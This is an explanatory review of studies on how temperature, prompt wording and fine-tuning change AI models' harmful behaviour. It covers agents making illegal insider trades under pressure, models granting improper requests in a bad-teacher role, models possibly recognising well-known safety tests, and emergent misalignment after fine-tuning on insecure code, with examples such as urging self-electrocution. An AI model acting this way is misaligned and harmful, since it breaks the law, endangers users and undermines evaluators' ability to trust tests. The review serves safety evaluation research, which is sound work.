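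To test for harmful replies, the researchers told each model to play a bad teacher who was incompetent, offensive, lazy or willing to grant improper requests. For each of these four flaws, they combined five role descriptions with five student messages, for a total of 100 prompts per model. The raters marked a reply as harmful if it taught something false, insulted or neglected the student, or agreed to something like leaking exam answers. A high harmful response rate therefore shows that a model will follow an instruction to be a bad teacher, but not how it would teach without that instruction.

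The raters agreed well with one another. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80 for moral stage and 0.99 for harm.

Jiang and colleagues repeated all three tests at temperatures of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They fixed top-p at 0.7 and limited replies to 512 tokens. They also ran the dilemmas in Chinese, and tested Alibaba's Qwen3-235B with its reasoning mode on and off.

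### How large each effect was

The differences below are calculated from the scores in the paper's appendix. All are for English prompts except those in the language row, which cover only the dilemmas.

| What changed | Moral stage score (1 to 3) | Harmful response rate (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0 to 1, largest range within any model | 0.11 (GPT-4.1) | 0.12 (R1-Distill-8B) |
| Temperature from 0 to 1, range within Qwen3-235B with reasoning on | 0.06 | 0.04 |
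| Reasoning switched on in Qwen3-235B, T = 0 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Language changed from English to Chinese, largest change, T = 0 | 0.95 (DeepSeek-R1) | – |
| Range between models, T = 0 | 0.84 (1.97 to 2.81) | 0.79 (0.13 to 0.92) |

On both measures, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models is more than six times the largest temperature range. Differences between models account for about 99 per cent of the variation in each set of scores. The remaining 1 per cent or less comes from temperature and chance differences between runs combined.

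Temperature did not change moral stage scores in a consistent direction either. Between T = 0 and T = 1, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.11, and the score of GLM-Z1-9B, a small Chinese reasoning model, rose by 0.08. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of about 0.01.

These averages could hide changes in how a model reasons about individual dilemmas. If its reply to one dilemma drops from level 3 to level 2 as temperature rises, and its reply to another goes from level 2 to level 3, the average stays the same.

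### Moral reasoning and the language of the prompt

On moral stage, the reasoning effect is hardly larger than the largest temperature effect. Raising GPT-4.1's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ratings of its 88 replies by ten levels in total, while switching on reasoning in Qwen3-235B raised the total by 13 levels. For scores around 2.7, chance can produce a difference of about 0.13 between two independent sets of 88 replies, so neither effect is clearly distinguishable from noise.

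GPT-4.1 is the extreme case among the 14 models, so a comparison within Qwen3-235B may be fairer. There, switching reasoning on or off changed the score by 0.13, about twice the 0.06 change from temperature with reasoning on. The gap between those two changes amounts to only six or seven replies.

Changing the language had a far larger effect, but only in some models:

| Model | English score, T = 0 | Chinese score, T = 0 |
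|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.00 | 2.93 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.00 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.99 | 2.88 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.99 | 2.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.75 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.75 | 2.64 |

Five models gained between 0.85 and 0.95 in Chinese, while the other nine changed by at most 0.13 in either direction. In English, the raters placed nearly every reply from the five that gained at level 2, whatever the temperature. Size does not explain the split, because Qwen2.5-32B scored well in English while both the smaller and the larger Qwen2.5 models did not.

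The five low scorers also account for most of the spread between models. Without them, the English scores at T = 0 run from 2.58 to 2.81, a range of 0.23 instead of 0.84. The share of variation due to temperature and chance together then rises from under 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. It rises because the nine remaining models are more alike, even though temperature's effect on them is the same in both calculations.

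### Harmful replies

Reasoning had a clearer effect on harmful replies. At T = 0, Qwen3-235B gave 68 harmful replies to the 100 prompts with reasoning off and 89 with it on. Most of the increase came from one category:

| Flaw in the assigned role | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Offensiveness | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Laziness | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Granting improper requests | 0.00 | 0.56 |
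| All prompts | 0.68 | 0.89 |

With reasoning off, the model already played the incompetent, offensive or lazy teacher in most cases, so there was little room for an increase. It never granted an improper request with reasoning off, but granted one in 14 of 25 cases with reasoning on, which accounts for two thirds of the extra harmful replies.

If the 100 prompts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall increase would run from about 0.10 to 0.32. The true uncertainty is probably greater because the prompts reuse the same role descriptions and student messages. Still, the increase is much larger than the change of 0.04 or 0.05 that temperature made to the rate in either mode of this model.

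The cause is somewhat uncertain because Jiang and colleagues told the raters to consider both the reasoning and the final answer. If the raters saw the model's intermediate thinking, switching on the reasoning mode gave them more text that could contain something harmful. Scoring only the final answers would show whether the mode changes what the student receives or only what the model writes beforehand.

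Temperature had its largest overall effect on R1-Distill-8B, a small Llama model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Its harmful response rate fell from 0.55 at T = 0 to 0.43 at T = 1, contrary to the common assumption that low settings are safer. The drop came mostly from the incompetent role, where the rate fell from 0.48 to 0.16. Claude 3.7's harmful response rate stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 at every temperature.

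Single categories sometimes changed more than the overall rates suggest. DeepSeek-R1 granted improper requests in 71 per cent of counted replies at T = 0 and 40 per cent at T = 0.25, while its overall rate fell only from 0.92 to 0.85. With about 25 replies in each category, chance would not usually produce a difference of 31 percentage points in one comparison. But 14 models and four categories make 56 combinations, so a few large changes are to be expected.

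Some replies are also missing from the counts. With 25 prompts in a category, every rate should be a multiple of 0.04, but DeepSeek-R1 has a rate of 0.71. If each category had 25 replies, GPT-4.1's overall rate at T = 0 would be 0.82, the average of its four category rates, but the reported rate is 0.86. About nine missing replies in the improper-request category would explain the difference. This 0.04 gap is as large as many of the temperature effects, so it matters whether the missing replies were refusals, technical failures or something else.

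### Why the design made temperature look weak

The personality test was almost certain to produce stable results across temperatures. Each model answered with a single number, and temperature cannot change which single token is most likely. The researchers kept only the most common of ten answers, which discarded most of the variation that temperature creates. A model that chose 5 every time at T = 0 and seven times out of ten at T = 1 would score 5 at both settings.

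Most models' scores barely changed with temperature. GPT-4.1's average on the teacher scale stayed between 5.33 and 5.37. Baichuan2-7B was the exception. Its average rose steadily from 3.64 at T = 0 to 4.19 at T = 1, and its fairness score ranged from 2.17 to 4.17. Part of this variation may be due to the small sample, since ten draws cannot reliably identify the most likely rating if a model divides its probability among several.

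The top-p setting reduced the effect of temperature in all three tests. A threshold of 0.7 leaves only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 70 per cent. Suppose a model would begin a refusal 75 per cent of the time and a harmful answer 25 per cent of the time at $T = 1$. With top-p at 0.7, it always refuses. Lowering the temperature makes the refusal more likely, so the result is the same at all five settings. Without truncation, the harmful answer would appear in a quarter of runs at $T = 1$ and almost never near $T = 0$.

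The finding therefore applies to temperature with top-p set to 0.7. A study that discarded no tokens could find a larger effect with the same models and prompts. Six of the 14 models may also not have run at the requested temperature, because the researchers reached them through providers' interfaces, and some providers ignore or rescale the setting.

For the dilemmas and the harmful-role prompts, the basic design called for one reply per prompt at each temperature. That is enough to estimate an average over 88 or 100 prompts, but not to measure how often a model would change its answer to the same prompt. Libert and colleagues, by contrast, ran the same trading scenario hundreds of times, so they could detect changes in a single decision.

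### Problems with the statistical tests

Jiang and colleagues report that the seven reasoning models had significantly higher moral stage scores than the other seven, overall and in four of the five dilemma categories. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every model in one group with every model in the other. The p-value for the overall score was 0.018, meaning that if the groups did not differ, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 2 per cent of the time.

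Recalculating from the published scores at T = 0 gives a different answer. Comparing each of the seven reasoning models with each of the seven others makes 49 pairs. The reasoning model scored higher in 33 pairs and tied in one, while chance alone would give an average of 24.5. The p-value is about 0.3, which is no real evidence of a difference.

The test gives a value close to 0.018 if each model counts five times, once for each temperature, so that it compares 35 scores with 35. The paper's group averages also point to this explanation. For dilemmas about care and formal rules, the reported average for reasoning models is 2.50, which is close to the average over all five temperatures, while the average at T = 0 alone would be 2.44.

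The test counts five runs of one model as five independent models, which is a mistake. DeepSeek-V3 scored 2.00, 1.99, 2.00, 2.00 and 2.00, so its last four scores add almost no information about whether reasoning models in general do better.

The test of Qwen3-235B's reasoning mode has a similar weakness. The researchers used a paired t-test with 4 degrees of freedom, one less than the number of pairs, so there were five pairs, which appear to be the five temperatures. Such a test can show that the increase in harmful replies was consistent across temperatures, but not whether it would appear with other prompts or in other models. A better test would match the two modes' replies prompt by prompt, though the increase of 21 in 100 is large enough that it would probably still be significant.

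The evidence for a difference between the groups is somewhat stronger for harmful replies. At T = 0, the reasoning models average 0.77 and the others 0.50, and the same Mann–Whitney calculation with seven models in each group gives a p-value of about 0.05. But the models differ in much more than reasoning, so the comparison cannot identify what caused the difference.

### Irregularities and limitations

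Several entries in the Chinese results need checking against the raw data. At temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, GLM-Z1-9B has the same scores as Qwen3-235B with reasoning off, both overall and in all five dilemma categories. At a temperature of 0, Qwen3-235B with reasoning off has the same scores in Chinese as in English in every column.

These entries affect the main comparisons. If they are correct, GLM-Z1-9B's Chinese score falls from 2.87 at T = 0 to 2.68 and then rises to 2.90 at T = 1. That 0.22 range would be the largest temperature effect on moral stage in either language, and it depends entirely on the three matching rows. In the other Chinese results, temperature changed no model's score by more than 0.09. The English scores for Qwen3-235B with reasoning off are one side of the comparison that produced the 0.13 reasoning effect.

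Baichuan2-7B's Chinese results include a score of 2.84 in a category with 13 dilemmas. No average of 13 or fewer whole-number ratings comes to 2.84.

The overall scores have a smaller discrepancy. The paper's formula weights each category by its number of dilemmas, but the published scores match a plain average of the five categories. For R1-Distill-8B in English at T = 0, the plain average is 2.58 and the weighted one is 2.53. The difference is small, but it is about as large as the temperature effect in many models.

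Jiang and colleagues first posted the paper in August 2025 and revised it until November. In an earlier, 12-model version, they listed four limitations. They had tested only in English and used only one hand-written wording of each prompt. They also considered 12 models too few to represent the field, and noted that rating scales may draw socially desirable answers from models. The published version added the Chinese dilemmas and the two modes of Qwen3-235B, which partly address the concerns about language and coverage. Neither addition addresses the concern about wording. In the agent experiments by Libert and colleagues, changes in wording could change one model's behaviour almost completely.

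### What the study says about training

The paper's results section ranks reasoning mode above temperature in influence, but its conclusion groups reasoning architecture with sampling settings and ranks both below alignment and language. The results on harmful replies support the first ranking, at least for Qwen3-235B. For moral stage, reasoning and temperature had effects of similar size, and language had a much larger effect in five models.

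The experiment does not directly support ranking alignment as the most important influence, because the researchers did not change any model's training. They inferred alignment's influence from the large differences between models and the small effect of temperature. But the 14 models differ in much besides alignment, and neither finding identifies which part of a model's history caused the differences.

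QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct offer the closest thing to a training comparison. Alibaba built both from the same pretrained model but gave them different post-training, with QwQ trained to reason at length. At T = 0 in English, QwQ has a harmful response rate of 0.82, compared with 0.46 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 0.36 difference is three times the largest temperature effect, which suggests that post-training can matter much more than temperature for this kind of harm.

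The same pair shows no consistent difference in moral reasoning, with QwQ scoring 0.75 lower than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in English but 0.16 higher in Chinese. DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which also share a pretrained base, differ by only 0.03 in English and 0.01 in Chinese. Even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, because the reasoning models also reasoned during the test.

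## Temperature sweeps on agents, refusals and moral consistency

The teacher study averaged single replies to roughly a hundred prompts. Libert and colleagues instead ran one situation hundreds of times at each temperature and counted how often the model broke the law. Temperature made a very large difference in two models, a small one in a third, and no detectable difference in three others.

### The insider-trading sweep

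The situation comes from a 2024 paper in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested whether models under pressure would break the law and deceive their users. The model plays a trading agent at a company in financial trouble. It receives a tip about an unannounced merger and a reminder that management disapproves of trading on inside information. A scripted history leads up to this moment, and the model then either trades on the tip or does not.

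Libert and colleagues tested seven models on the scenario at 11 temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They ran each model 300 times at each temperature, for a total of 23,100 runs, and kept top-p at 1 so that the software discarded no tokens.

DeepSeek V3.1's violation rate rose from 5.3 per cent to 53.3 per cent at $T = 0.6$, then declined. Qwen3 235B's rose from 1.7 per cent to about 30 per cent. The rates for Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B were indistinguishable from zero at every temperature tested.

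Mistral Small 3.2 24B broke the law in 59 to 76 per cent of runs at each temperature, and did so slightly less often as the temperature rose. That 17-percentage-point gap is larger than chance would usually produce. If the true rate had stayed at 67 per cent, the highest and lowest rates among 11 batches of 300 runs would typically differ by about 9 points.

Libert and colleagues list a seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B, among those they sampled but describe no pattern for it. In *Low Temperature Evaluations*, a short summary of the experiment, Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) count only six models and do not mention Llama. It seems best to leave Llama out of any tally of how many models respond to temperature.

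Most of the rise in DeepSeek's and Qwen's rates happened at low temperatures. Henselmans and Prinzhorn put DeepSeek's rate at about 50 per cent and Qwen's at about 25 per cent by $T = 0.5$, with the sharpest increase before $T = 0.3$. Someone who compared only $T = 0.5$ with $T = 0.7$ would have seen DeepSeek stay near 50 per cent and Qwen rise by about five points.

This matters for safety testing because, as Henselmans and Prinzhorn point out, evaluators usually choose $T = 0$ for reproducibility. Such a test would put DeepSeek's violation rate at about 5 per cent, while a business running the model at $T = 0.7$ would see about 50 per cent. For Mistral, a test at $T = 0$ would probably overstate the risk at higher temperatures, though the error would be much smaller.

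Percentage points describe these changes better than ratios, because there are so few violations at $T = 0$ that a handful more or fewer can nearly double the ratio while barely changing the difference in percentage points. Libert and colleagues call DeepSeek's rise tenfold, and on their figures Qwen's is about eighteenfold. The earlier summary gives a rate of about 3 per cent at $T = 0$ for both models, which would make DeepSeek's rise about eighteenfold and Qwen's tenfold.

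### Why a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer

Greedy decoding sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt. If it were perfectly repeatable, every violation rate at $T = 0$ would be either 0 or 100 per cent, but DeepSeek made illegal trades in 16 of 300 runs (5.3 per cent) and Qwen in five (1.7 per cent). Mistral was even less predictable. Its rate never exceeded 76 per cent, so it must have declined the trade in at least 72 of the 300 runs at $T = 0$.

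Libert and colleagues do not trace the cause, but rounding can produce this behaviour. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a computer that keeps three significant figures rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

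A model's token scores come from very long sums of this kind. Companies that host models usually process many users' requests together, and the size of the group can change how the hardware splits up the sums, so the same prompt may get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. This usually has no effect, because the top token leads by a wide margin. When two tokens nearly tie, however, the tiny difference decides which one greedy decoding picks, and every later token builds on a different text.

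Rounding is more likely to change the output somewhere in a long answer. If it changed the chosen token once in every 1,000 tokens on average, a 500-token answer would have about a 39 per cent chance of diverging.

Rounding error acts rather like a very small temperature. Sampling at temperature $T$ is exactly equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution, multiplied by $T$, to every token's score and then picking the token with the highest score.

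Rounding may not be the only cause. A hosting company can replace a requested temperature of 0 with a small positive number, or send identical requests to machines with different hardware or software. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on their own machines can remove most of these causes by fixing the order of the calculations, though this usually slows the model down.

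Libert and colleagues repeated whole batches six times at a fixed temperature. The batches differed by 3 to 10 percentage points, and these differences did not shrink at lower temperatures. They conclude that $T = 0$ does not make an evaluation reproducible.

That conclusion is right, but the variation is about as large as chance alone would produce. The highest and lowest of six such batches typically differ by about 7 points if the true violation rate is 50 per cent, and by about 3 points if it is 5 per cent. More runs per batch would shrink these differences at any temperature, while lowering the temperature would shrink them only if it moved the violation rate closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

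The same difficulty affects evaluations in which a second model grades the first one's answers, because a grader that gives different verdicts on the same answer can make a stable model look unstable. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, describes such graders as standard in safety evaluations, where their verdicts may influence whether a developer releases a model. Tamba considers temperature control necessary but not sufficient for reproducible grading. The insider-trading format avoids the problem because software can detect the trade in the model's reply.

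### Changing the words and keeping the temperature

In a second experiment, Libert and colleagues fixed the temperature at 0.7 and changed the text of the scenario instead. They varied the names of the AI system, its manager, the company, the stock and the software tools, as well as the formatting and the wording and sentence structure of the messages. In other variants, they changed the tool names and the wording together, or everything at once. They kept the decision and its trade-offs the same and ran each variant 300 times.

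The table compares the gap between each model's highest and lowest violation rates in the two experiments, in percentage points:

| Model | Temperature from 0 to 1, original text | Different texts, T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 48 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | about 28 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 17 | 71.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no figure given | 88.7 |

In every model with figures for both, changing the text made more difference than changing the temperature. Llama never broke the law under some variants of the text but broke it in 88.7 per cent of runs under others. Temperature hardly affected Mistral, but the model was about as sensitive to the text as DeepSeek.

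The comparison somewhat favours the text, because the gap between the best and worst variants tends to grow as researchers try more of them. But with 300 runs per variant, chance would add only about ten points to this gap, so it cannot explain gaps of 50 to 90 points.

The effect was larger when more of the text changed. Libert and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other. Across the four models that sometimes broke the law, V averaged 0.11 to 0.16 for changing the name of the stock, the tools, the AI system or the manager. It averaged 0.20 to 0.25 for changing the company's name or the formatting, and above 0.53 for any change that included the wording. Wording changes alone moved DeepSeek's violation rate by 49.5 points, about as much as the entire temperature sweep.

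The temperature sweep used only the original wording, and the wording variants ran only at $T = 0.7$, so nobody knows whether DeepSeek's steep curve would appear with different wording. Results from the original wording may be a poor guide to results from the variants. A follow-up to the wording experiment, Aithos Foundation's *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, reports that failures often centre on the prompts that evaluators use. It recommends testing with families of equivalent prompts, some of them unpublished.

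Libert and colleagues describe temperature as "orthogonal" to (independent of) the inconsistency they found across wordings. Their data do not establish this, and the softmax formula gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose one token determines the verdict, and two wordings produce violation rates of 60 and 40 per cent at $T = 0.7$. Greedy decoding would change the rates to 100 and 0 per cent, widening the gap between the wordings from 20 points to 100. An agent that writes at length before acting may behave differently, but finding out how would require an experiment that varies temperature and wording together.

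### Refusals

In 2023, researchers found that changing decoding settings alone could undo refusals in the open-weight models of that time. The insider-trading results suggest that newer open-weight models differ in how much temperature affects them. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B declined the illegal trade across the whole temperature range. As the temperature changed, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3 235B went from almost always declining to trading illegally in about half and a third of runs, respectively. These results cannot show whether the 2023 weakness has gone, because declining a trade in a simulated job is not the same as refusing a user's harmful request.

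Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B, which never traded illegally at any temperature, also produced no violations in a combined 27,000 runs of scenarios with altered text. If the runs were split equally, each model completed 9,000 without a violation, which makes a true average rate above 0.03 per cent unlikely. A single batch of 300 runs without a violation would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1 per cent.

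Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for this steadiness. The models may reliably recognise insider trading as wrong, or their training may have taught them to recognise this well-known test and refuse it. Changing names and sentences cannot show which explanation is right, because every variant keeps the structure of the published scenario, and neither can a flat temperature curve. The researchers therefore built new scenarios for their main study, in which Claude and GPT models were far less steady across wordings.

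The curves may also be flat because a provider ignored the requested temperatures, in which case part of the sweep ran at a single setting. Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 run only on servers that their developers or partner companies control, so the temperatures in the sweep are the ones requested and not necessarily the ones used.

One can also test how stable a refusal is by repeating a prompt with different seeds. A seed is the number that starts the sequence of random draws, so changing it changes which tokens the software picks. If a model refuses with probability $r$ and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs do not all agree is

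$$1 - r^n - (1-r)^n$$

For DeepSeek's decision to decline the trade, for example, $r$ is 0.947 at $T = 0$, so the chance of seeing any disagreement is 24 per cent in five runs and 66 per cent in 20. At $T = 0.6$, $r$ is 0.467 and the chance is 93 per cent in five runs.

The share of refusals that "flip" therefore depends on the number of seeds as well as on the model. A study with five seeds per prompt would usually record this decision as stable at $T = 0$, while one with 20 would usually record it as unstable, even though the model behaved the same way in both. Reporting the refusal rate for each prompt avoids this problem.

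### Agreement between moral answers

Bonagiri and colleagues concluded in 2024 that moral consistency does not depend on temperature, while Costa and colleagues found in 2025 that moral robustness falls rapidly as temperature rises. The results are compatible because the headline findings concern different kinds of consistency.

Bonagiri and colleagues used a score they named SaGE to measure how closely free-form answers agreed with each other. A language model first condensed each question and answer into a "rule of thumb", a short statement about right and wrong. Software then turned the rules into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and more similar rules received a higher score. The highest score among 11 models was 0.681 out of 1.

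Only the score for questions repeated word for word fell as temperature rose. Bonagiri and colleagues argue that the steady score for paraphrases matters more, because people rarely use identical words.

But temperature can change a model's answers even when the line for paraphrases is flat. Suppose a question has five wordings, and a model is more likely to answer "Yes" to three of them and "No" to the other two. Greedy decoding always picks the more likely answer, so repeated runs of one wording agree 100 per cent of the time, while pairs of different wordings agree 40 per cent of the time. If a higher temperature makes the model give the more likely answer to each wording only 80 per cent of the time, agreement between repeated runs falls to 68 per cent, but agreement between different wordings rises only to 46 per cent.

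Temperature affects every answer in this example, but it hardly changes the average agreement between wordings because some pairs agree less and others agree more. The flat line that Bonagiri and colleagues found is therefore what one would expect if different wordings already led a model towards different answers. If all the wordings led it towards the same answer, agreement between paraphrases would fall as temperature rose, just as agreement between repeated runs does.

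The SaGE score is also a fairly loose measure of moral agreement. Its correlation with human judgements of whether answers meant the same thing was 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation. This was better than the alternatives Bonagiri and colleagues tried, but the score could still miss changes in verdict. It can respond to other interventions, though. When they told GPT-3.5 which rule of thumb to follow, its consistency across paraphrases rose from 0.438 to 0.548.

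The persona study separates the same two kinds of variation. Costa and colleagues define moral robustness by repeated answers in the same role, and moral susceptibility by how far the ratings shift when the role changes. To calculate susceptibility, they average the model's ratings for each question in each of the 100 roles, take the standard deviation of those averages, and then average the standard deviations over all 30 questions.

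In the five OpenAI models, susceptibility changed more moderately than robustness between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.3.

A small calculation shows why. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a model in a given role has an 80 per cent chance of rating a statement 4 and a 20 per cent chance of rating it 3. The average is 3.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4. At $T = 0.3$, the probability of a 4 rises to 99 per cent. The average rises only to 3.99, but the standard deviation falls to about 0.1. Robustness, the inverse of the typical standard deviation, would rise fourfold. Susceptibility depends on the averages, which have moved by less than 0.2 points on the 0-to-5 scale.

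Multiplying a model's robustness by its susceptibility gives the ratio of the role's influence to that of random sampling. At $T = 0.1$, the role moved the five OpenAI models' ratings about 8 to 12 times as much as random sampling did. This ratio would shrink at higher temperatures, because random variation grows faster than the role's effect.

Both studies found that answers to an identical prompt agree less as temperature rises, but that temperature has less effect on how much answers change when the prompt changes. The second finding has different implications in each study, because a paraphrase should not alter a moral judgement, whereas a change of character is supposed to alter the ratings. Sensitivity to wording is therefore a fault, but sensitivity to the role may only mean that the model is doing what the user asked.

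### Why one answer at each temperature is not enough

Researchers can test a model at several temperatures and still learn almost nothing about their effect. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model 17 moral prompts at six temperatures from 0 to 0.5 and kept one answer for each combination of prompt and temperature. They recorded which of the model's neurons (its basic computing units) were most active, and counted how many of these had automatically generated descriptions that mentioned ethics.

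The ethics-labelled share stayed between 5.7 and 6.0 per cent at every temperature. Dasdan and colleagues rightly warn that without repeated answers these results "cannot establish temperature invariance", because a single answer can reveal little.

Suppose raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 increased the chance of a certain verdict from 5 to 30 per cent. If we sampled one answer at each temperature, about two-thirds of the time neither would give that verdict ($0.95 \times 0.70 \approx 0.67$), and we would miss the change. Two answers can also differ when temperature has no effect. If the chance were 30 per cent at both temperatures, they would still differ 42 per cent of the time.

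Averaging over prompts helps, but 17 prompts are not many. If every prompt showed the same increase from 5 to 30 per cent, a typical result would be one such verdict at the lower temperature and five at the higher. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 17 per cent of the time. Averaging can also hide opposite changes on different prompts, as in the teacher study.

About 35 runs at each temperature would usually be enough to detect a large effect, such as a rise from 5 to 30 per cent. Detecting small changes takes far more runs. Near a rate of 50 per cent, even the 300 runs that Libert and colleagues used can reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

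The Llama measurements may also be stable partly because of how the neurons are scored. In the study's main data, each neuron's score combines its activity while the model processes the prompt with its activity while the model generates the answer. Temperature affects only the choice of answer tokens, so it cannot change the activity during the prompt. If the earlier temperature data combined the two in the same way, part of every score could not vary with temperature. The temperature analysis also covers neuron labels, not verdicts, so stable labels would not rule out large changes in what the model recommended.

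### When temperature has a large effect

The table lists the largest effect reported for each outcome. Where the studies report the direction of a change but not its size, the table gives only the direction.

| Outcome | Models | Temperatures | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal trades (Libert and colleagues) | DeepSeek V3.1 | 0 to 1 | Up 48 points, from 5.3 to 53.3% |
| Illegal trades | Qwen3 235B | 0 to 1 | Up about 28 points, from 1.7 to about 30% |
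| Illegal trades | Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0 to 1 | Range of 17 points, with a slight decline |
| Illegal trades | Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | 0 to 1 | None detected |
| Agreement on an identical question (Bonagiri and colleagues) | Models available in 2023 | Several values | Falls |
| Agreement across paraphrases | Models available in 2023 | Several values | Almost none |
| Agreement of ratings in the same role (Costa and colleagues) | Five OpenAI models | 0.3 to 1.3 | Falls rapidly |
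| Shift in ratings between roles | Five OpenAI models | 0.3 to 1.3 | Moderate change |
| Share of ethics-labelled neurons (Dasdan and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0 to 0.5 | Range of 0.3 points |

The largest changes in what models did all come from the insider-trading sweep. Its temperatures started at 0, where rates changed fastest, and its top-p of 1 left unlikely tokens available. The models could write text before acting, so early random choices could alter the decision. Libert and colleagues counted one specific action over hundreds of runs, so changes on other prompts could not cancel out a change in its rate. The teacher study differed on most of these points, including its top-p of 0.7, and found small effects. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

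Even under these conditions, temperature strongly affected only two of the six models with reported results, DeepSeek and Qwen. Both rarely broke the law at $T = 0$ but evidently still gave the illegal trade a substantial probability, so they made it more often under ordinary sampling. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B apparently did not give it a substantial probability.

A test at $T = 0$ alone could easily miss the difference between Qwen and Claude. At that setting, Qwen made five illegal trades in 300 runs, and Claude's rate was indistinguishable from zero. If Claude made none, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. At $T = 0.7$, the gap was about 30 percentage points.

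## Experiments that change fine-tuning or training data

Researchers can also keep the decoding settings fixed and change the model. They fine-tune it on chosen examples, or pretrain a new one on altered text, and compare the changed model's answers with the original's. Any difference beyond chance then comes from the training. The reported differences range from almost nothing to more than 50 percentage points and, like the effects of temperature, vary greatly from model to model.

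### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour could make it behave badly in general, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models on programming requests answered with insecure code, meaning code with security holes. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. *Nature* published a version of Betley and colleagues' work in January 2026.

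According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code presented as teaching material. The second control is more informative because the model still learned to write flawed code, but for a different apparent reason. The flaws alone therefore cannot explain the harmful answers.

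In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with several other artificial datasets and with reinforcement learning on reasoning models. They also found it in models without safety training, so it can't come only from undoing that training.

### How much models differ

Domingues and colleagues applied one training recipe to eight open-weight models and 13 datasets, a total of 104 combinations. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Each model went through each dataset once. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each free-form prompt at temperature 1, and two other models graded the answers for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. The researchers left out test questions on the same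 subject as the training data.

Twelve of the datasets also had a control model, trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls hardly changed, so the shifts came from the content of the answers and not from fine-tuning itself.

The study expresses each shift as a fraction of the room a model had left to get worse:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

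where $r$ is the rate of a bad behaviour. A model that starts at 20 per cent and shifts by 0.565, for example, ends at about 65 per cent. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets:

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 |
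| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 |

Model size doesn't explain the order. The changes in deception are also smaller than they look, because the models were already deceptive in 46 to 70 per cent of answers before training. From that starting range, Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425 is a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

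Damage to the model may explain part of Ministral's large shift. Ministral lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and a less able model gives more bad answers even if its leanings haven't changed. Domingues and colleagues scored only coherent answers, which removes the worst of this problem but leaves a smaller and possibly unusual set of answers.

Qwen3.8-27B's misalignment rate went from 13.5 to 13.7 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning, but the small change may reflect the training method. Unusually, only 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The LoRA recipe changed the attention weights in those 16 layers but not the corresponding parts of the other 48. Other training methods might still misalign the model.

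The original insecure-code result did not replicate in these models. After training on insecure code, their average rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions used by Betley and colleagues was 0.00. Discrimination still shifted by 0.18 on the wider test, so the eight questions did not capture the full effect. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour in the wider test.

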